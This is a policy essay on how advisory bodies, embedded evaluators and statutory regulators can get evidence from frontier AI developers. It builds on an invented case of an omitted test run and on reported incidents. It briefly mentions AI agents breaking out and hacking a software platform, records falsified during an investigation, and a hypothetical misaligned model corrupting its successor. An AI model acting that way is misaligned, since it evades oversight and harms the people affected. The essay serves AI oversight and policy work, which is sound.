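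New York's RAISE Act will require similar disclosures from 1 January 2027 and creates an oversight office in the state's financial regulator. A 2025 version on the State Senate's website, since amended, let the attorney general see a developer's unredacted safety protocol on request. The unredacted protocol would help show whether a company had redacted too much, but it wouldn't reveal a bug in how an evaluation was scored.

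Illinois was the first state to require annual independent audits of whether developers follow their frontier AI safeguards. Because the audits start in 2028, nobody yet knows how auditors and companies will settle disputes over access. An Illinois auditor could have the same difficulty as one under the FRONTIER Act if a company argues that the scoring code is irrelevant to compliance.

Two California bills from 2025 concern the reviewers. SB 813, as introduced, would let the attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models, and would give certified developers a defence in some lawsuits. Developers that wanted this defence would have a reason to open their records, but others could keep theirs closed. AB 1405 would create a state register and rules of conduct for AI auditors. The rules could make auditors more trustworthy without giving them more access.

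A federal law could override the states' requirements. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new obligations on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Trahan's revisions would preserve state laws that protect the public more than the federal law does, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. But none of the main federal attempts to override those laws over the following year was a statute, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

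### What AISI can obtain without a statute

AISI is part of a British government department, but no Act of Parliament entitles it to models, test logs or interviews. Companies have still let it test unreleased models and shown it details of their filters, though they sometimes gave it only a few days to do the work.

AISI works with Britain's national security agencies, so it can draw on knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks that private reviewers rarely have. This gives a developer a reason to cooperate if it wants to know whether its model would help a real attacker. The developer has less reason to let AISI check records that might embarrass it, and AISI can't fine it for refusing.

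Some British regulators have compulsory powers. The Information Commissioner, for example, can order a company to explain how it uses personal data and can inspect its systems. Those powers could help after a model leaked medical records, but not in assessing whether the model could help someone make a pathogen.

If Parliament gave AISI a right to evidence, Britain would still have to enforce that right against companies whose staff and computers are mostly in the United States. The EU enforces its rules by making compliance a condition of selling in Europe and basing fines on worldwide turnover. Britain could do the same, but its market is smaller, so a developer might prefer to release a model there late or not at all.

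## Choosing between advice, access by consent and legal powers

The three arrangements are easiest to compare when each has to deal with the same omission. The case below is invented.

Under a developer's rules, a model crosses the cyber threshold if it breaks into at least 10 of 20 simulated company networks. In a test on 3 March, it breaks into 6. On 17 March, an engineer repeats the test with ten times the token budget and a harness that keeps better notes, and the model breaks into 12. Her manager thinks the harness is too experimental for the second result to count. The company reports only the first result on 24 March and plans to release the model on 7 April.

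Nobody should average the two scores, because if the 12 successes are genuine, the model is over the threshold whatever it scored with the weaker setup. Evidence of the second run survives in the index of test runs, the records of computing use, a chat thread and the memories of four employees.

### Who would find the omitted run

The advisory body meets on 26 March and sees slides that show a score of 6. The executive presenting them may not know about the second run. The body may learn of it only if a member asks in writing for the highest score in any run of this test. That question should reach the testing team, and the body could have an answer within two days.

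The company could refuse to answer because the question covers unfinished research. The members could then advise against release and, if their terms allow, publish the question and the refusal. They still wouldn't know about the run, and the company could release the model anyway.

An embedded team with employee-level access can open the index itself. To find a single omitted result, the team should list every run of the reported test, sort the runs by score and compare the highest with the report. That takes minutes, so the team could know by 25 March. If the index lists 200 runs and the team reads only 20 at random, it has a one in ten chance of reading the omitted one.

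Narrower terms make this harder. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its staff will see selected evaluations and a handful of models. They can request more, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. The engineer also might not be able to tell assessors privately. Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo's agreement requires assessors to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee it hasn't pre-approved. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to other staff. In the invented case, the company would learn that the engineer wanted to talk, and her manager could probably guess why.

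The terms also determine what the team can publish before 7 April. METR's terms at Anthropic would let the team say that the report had left out a result above the threshold, but Transluce's terms would not, because the model would still be internal-only. Transluce will give its full findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, whose members could at least question executives before a release.

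*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix the problems assessors find before they are published. Such a delay makes sense for a security flaw that attackers could exploit. But a company can correct an incomplete report in an afternoon, and a 30-day wait would delay publication of that finding until well after the release.

If the developer refuses to open the index, the embedded team can disclose the refusal. Transluce plans to publish what it requested, what OpenAI declined and how the refusals affected its conclusions. Readers would know that something was missing, but not that it was a score of 12.

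A statutory body could learn of the run on 24 March if the law required developers to send the index with every report. If the body had to order the index separately on 27 March and gave the developer 14 days to reply, the answer would arrive on 10 April, three days after the release. The body could then question the engineer and her manager under oath and publish what it found, subject to any limits in the law. If the developer refused, the body would have to go to court.

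California's dispute with OpenAI suggests how slow that can be. *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) reports that the state's attorney general opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face attack in September and served a subpoena later that month. He sued on 16 November. His complaint alleges that OpenAI answered with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages (Smalley, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, 2026).

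OpenAI denies stonewalling and says it has briefed the attorney general's office several times, according to *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (Myrow, 2026). No court has tested the allegations, but the two sides were still arguing about the records nearly two months after the subpoena. With a delay that long, the hypothetical model would have been on sale for more than a month.

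### The argument for statutory powers

The case for giving a review body legal powers has four premises:

1. Developers sometimes have reason to withhold evidence about dangerous capabilities.
2. Withheld evidence can change a reviewer's conclusion.
3. Reviewers can't secure that evidence by consent.
4. The law can secure it at an acceptable cost.

The first premise is the easiest to defend. The invented company keeps its release date by leaving out the second run. Real AI companies have often disclosed their agents' breakouts weeks or months late, and sometimes only after independent researchers found them, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*.

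Developers clearly have a motive to withhold evidence, which is all the premise requires. A developer could reply that it has at least as much reason to be open, since a cover-up that comes to light brings lawsuits and drives away customers. In September, OpenAI promised to err on the side of transparency even when an incident's significance is uncertain. But fear of exposure only encourages developers to disclose evidence that is likely to come out anyway, and few outsiders would ever hear of an abandoned test run. Late disclosure doesn't prove bad faith, though, because companies need time to investigate.

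The ten-test example, in which the reviewer learned almost nothing from three hand-picked passes, supports the second premise. But reviewers have repeatedly said that what companies removed didn't matter much, which counts against it. Reuters reports that METR and Redwood changed the structure, emphasis and tone of their Hugging Face report after hearing from OpenAI, but said that nothing else important to their conclusions was removed.

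But those reviewers had seen the material OpenAI removed. They couldn't say the same about evidence they never received, and in the same investigation a fuller set of transcripts revealed falsified records that they had missed. The premise therefore holds for evidence that a company withholds from the reviewer. When a company withholds evidence only from readers, as Anthropic did with METR's redacted report, the reviewer's conclusion stands but readers can't check it. A power to compel evidence doesn't solve that problem unless it comes with a duty to publish.

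The third premise faces an objection from economics. Suppose everyone knows that developers keep an index of test runs. The developer with the cleanest index will show it. The next cleanest will then show its own to avoid being mistaken for the worst, and so on until people treat any refusal as an admission. Economists call this unravelling. If unravelling worked here, a public list of refusals could replace a subpoena.

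For unravelling to happen, reviewers have to know what to ask for, the public has to hear of refusals, and somebody has to act on them. The developer also needs to have no respectable excuse for refusing, and "trade secrets" often serves as one. Unravelling would not reveal a run that the developer had left out of the index.

Still, the premise is too strong, because consent has secured a great deal of evidence. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says its scheme aims to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of a company's systems and the company's own, and METR's access partly achieves this. But consent is unreliable when the people with the evidence don't want to give it. Most of the Essex inquiry's essential witnesses, for example, stayed away. A narrower premise, that consent can't secure evidence from a developer determined to hide it, is true and is enough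 for the argument.

The fourth premise is the least certain. A law can fail to secure evidence if the penalties are small or enforcement is slow. California is seeking $2,500 per violation. If a court found one violation for each of the 80 or so incidents that OpenAI reportedly admitted, the total for each defendant would be about $200,000. A court might count violations differently, and an order to change how OpenAI tests its models could cost much more. Myrow adds that federal investigations like the FTC's can take years.

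A law written for the purpose should work better. The EU can already demand test records and impose fines that would hurt a large company, but it has not yet published an evaluation based on those powers. Nobody has shown that a statutory body could examine every release at a reasonable cost. The argument therefore supports using legal powers for incidents, suspected concealment and occasional random checks, but not replacing all voluntary work with subpoenas.

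### Which arrangement suits which decision

| Decision | Who should lead | Main reason | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| A release due within days | A team already inside the company | Newcomers can't learn the systems, or enforce an order, in time | Compare the report with the index, and describe everything else as unreviewed |
| A periodic risk report | An embedded team for the evidence, with an advisory body for the threat model and thresholds | There is time for detailed work, and no sign of bad faith | An outside reviewer with the full index and several weeks |
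| A serious incident | A statutory body, helped by experts who already have clearance | Logs may disappear, and other companies hold some of the evidence | Investigators admitted by consent, who publish every refusal |
| Suspected concealment | A statutory body | The suspect would control a voluntary review | A regulator or court with general powers |

For a release, the reviewer should say when her finding expires. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that audit findings include the conditions under which they are valid and lapse automatically when a key assumption no longer holds. A finding based on the 3 March test, for example, might be valid only for the harness and token budget used in that test. In that case, it would have lapsed on 17 March, when the engineer changed both.

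Some risks begin long before a release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives the example of a misaligned model that, while staff are using it internally, tries to corrupt its successor. A periodic review can catch such problems if it covers internal models and the controls around them. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests periodic reviews of slow-changing matters such as governance, extra reviews after major releases or incidents, and automated monitoring in between.

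A periodic report also leaves time for a second opinion. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), the open letter that evaluators published in September, asks companies to embed several organisations and let them explain where their conclusions differ. Embedding more than one is worth the expense when the question depends on judgment, such as whether an experimental harness resembles what an attacker would use.

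After an incident, access by consent can come faster than access through legal powers. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack on 21 July, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), and agreed to METR and Redwood's investigation eight days later. The Alabama Attorney General (2026) announced a subpoena on 24 August, nearly five weeks after the disclosure. The heading of the Attorney General's *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026) shows that it came from a consumer protection office investigating deceptive trade practices.

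But METR and Redwood could investigate only what OpenAI had agreed to. The two approaches work best together. Experts can start work by consent while a legal order protects the records. Myrow reports that fifteen other states have since demanded that OpenAI preserve its Hugging Face records.

An embedded evaluator who finds signs of concealment should tell the statutory body before she confronts the company, so that the body can secure the records first. Her agreement has to permit this explicitly, or she may breach her duty of confidentiality by telling the body.

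### Minimum terms and signs that they were missing

Without the terms in the table, a clean result from each arrangement says little about whether the developer left something out.

| Arrangement | Minimum terms | Warning signs in the published review |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory body | The full index before any results; written answers to specific questions; the right to publish disagreements and refusals | It discusses only tests from the developer's own report; it lists no unanswered questions; it gives one shared opinion with no record of a vote |
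| Embedded team | Freedom to search test records; private conversations with any employee; publication without approval, including findings about unreleased models; notice before access ends | It covers "selected" tests; the company chose every interviewee; it reports only on released models; it doesn't mention redactions or refusals |
| Statutory body | Power to preserve and obtain records and to question staff; penalties large enough to matter; its own technical experts; a date by which it must publish | It relies on letters and executives' statements; it never mentions opening a log; it makes recommendations without giving findings |

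A warning sign can have an innocent explanation. An advisory body may be unanimous because its members agree, and a reviewer may leave out a refusal because it concerned something trivial. The reader should ask the reviewer about any warning sign and notice whether she is free to answer.

The Forum's letter says that embedded evaluators should disclose the nature of their access and the broader terms of their work. Transluce plans to do this in its final report, following the Forum's AEF-1 standard, and has already said that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Such disclosures could make its report look weaker than one that omits its terms. Readers should instead trust a review with undisclosed terms less, and treat it as if the developer had picked the evidence.

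### Access and the authority to stop a release

If the embedded team finds the run on 25 March and publishes it the next day, the company can still release the model on 7 April. Access lets a reviewer find the evidence, but stopping a release requires authority that usually belongs to the company's managers and board, or to a regulator or court. According to the Associated Press, California's attorney general can issue a subpoena himself but has to go to court to change how OpenAI works.

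Legal authority is of little use to a reviewer without access. If a regulator had been able to ban the model but had seen only the developer's report, it would have read the result of "6 out of 20" and allowed the release.

There are good reasons to give the two powers to different people. A reviewer who can stop a release shares the blame for every release she allows, which may make her too cautious, or reluctant to admit a mistake after she has approved a model. Employees may also tell her less if one remark could set their team back by months.

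But somebody has to respond to what the reviewer finds. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on development decisions. One modest solution is an automatic hold. The developer agrees in advance to delay the release by ten days if the reviewer states in writing that the developer's report left out a result above the threshold. During the hold, the developer must add the safeguards its rules require or explain publicly why the result doesn't count.

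In the invented case, the manager would get a chance to defend his decision. He might be right, for instance if the new harness had accidentally given the model the passwords. An unnecessary hold would lose the company ten days of sales, but nobody can take back a model wrongly released with public weights. A contractual hold still depends on the company keeping its word, so a regulator should be able to impose one when the company doesn't. The FRONTIER Act bill, for example, reserves emergency orders for imminent catastrophic risks, and an omitted test result would rarely establish such a risk by itself.

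### Using legal powers to support work by consent

A government could combine the three arrangements as follows:

1. The law requires developers to keep an automatic index of test runs and to send a copy to the statutory body each month.
2. An advisory body comments on threat models and thresholds before testing starts.
3. An embedded team does the routine checking by consent, under terms that it publishes.
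4. The team can refer listed problems to the statutory body, including a missing run, a refusal to open the index, a sudden end to its access and retaliation against a witness.
5. The statutory body orders the company to preserve the records within a day, obtains them, and publishes its findings. A regulator decides whether to stop the release.

The team and the statutory body make each other more effective. Suppose a company would gain $50 million by hiding a run, because it could release its model sooner. If the company weighs the odds, a fine will deter it only if the fine multiplied by the chance of discovery exceeds $50 million. If the statutory body relies on random checks and has a 10% chance of finding the run, the fine must exceed $500 million. If an embedded team raises that chance to 50%, a fine of just over $100 million is enough.

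This calculation applies only to deliberate concealment. The manager who sincerely thought the harness too experimental wasn't weighing the odds, so a larger fine might not have changed his mind. To catch a case like his, someone has to compare the report with the index.

Companies may share less with an embedded team that can report them to the authorities. A short, published list of reasons for referral would reduce this risk, because employees could still discuss ordinary mistakes freely. The statutory body may also wrongly assume that the embedded team is catching every problem. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the US board that oversees the auditors of listed companies, with the power to withdraw a reviewer's accreditation. Such a body could repeat a few randomly chosen reviews each year and publish what the first reviewers missed.

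### Staff and cost

The following rough budget assumes five developers and $300,000 a year for each full-time person, including equipment and office space. The staff numbers are illustrative.

| Arrangement | Staff | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory body | Nine members for ten days each, plus two full-time staff | About $0.7 million |
| Embedded teams | Six people at each developer | $9 million |
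| Statutory body | 40 technical, legal and security staff | $12 million |

Computing for one investigation a month on the scale of METR and Redwood's would add nearly $5 million a year. Six people per developer may also be too few. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, quoted by Global Security Mag, says the test of Anthropic's scheme is whether the number of embedded staff grows with the models' capabilities. Doubling the teams would bring their cost to $18 million.

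Qualified people will probably be harder to find than money. Having AI agents do more of the reading won't yet make up for the shortage, given the mistakes they made in the Hugging Face investigation. If a new statutory body hired 40 specialists from the existing evaluators, it could leave the teams it was meant to support without staff.

The body could instead keep a small permanent staff and call in outside evaluators for large investigations, excluding anyone who had recently worked with the developer concerned. It would need to pay these evaluators to be available and give them security clearance before an incident happens.

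In CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), the computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian says that evaluators need a viable business model. A levy could fund evaluators without letting developers choose whom they pay. If the five developers had combined annual revenue of $50 billion, a levy of 0.05% would raise $25 million a year, enough to pay for the staff in the table and leave about $3 million for computing.
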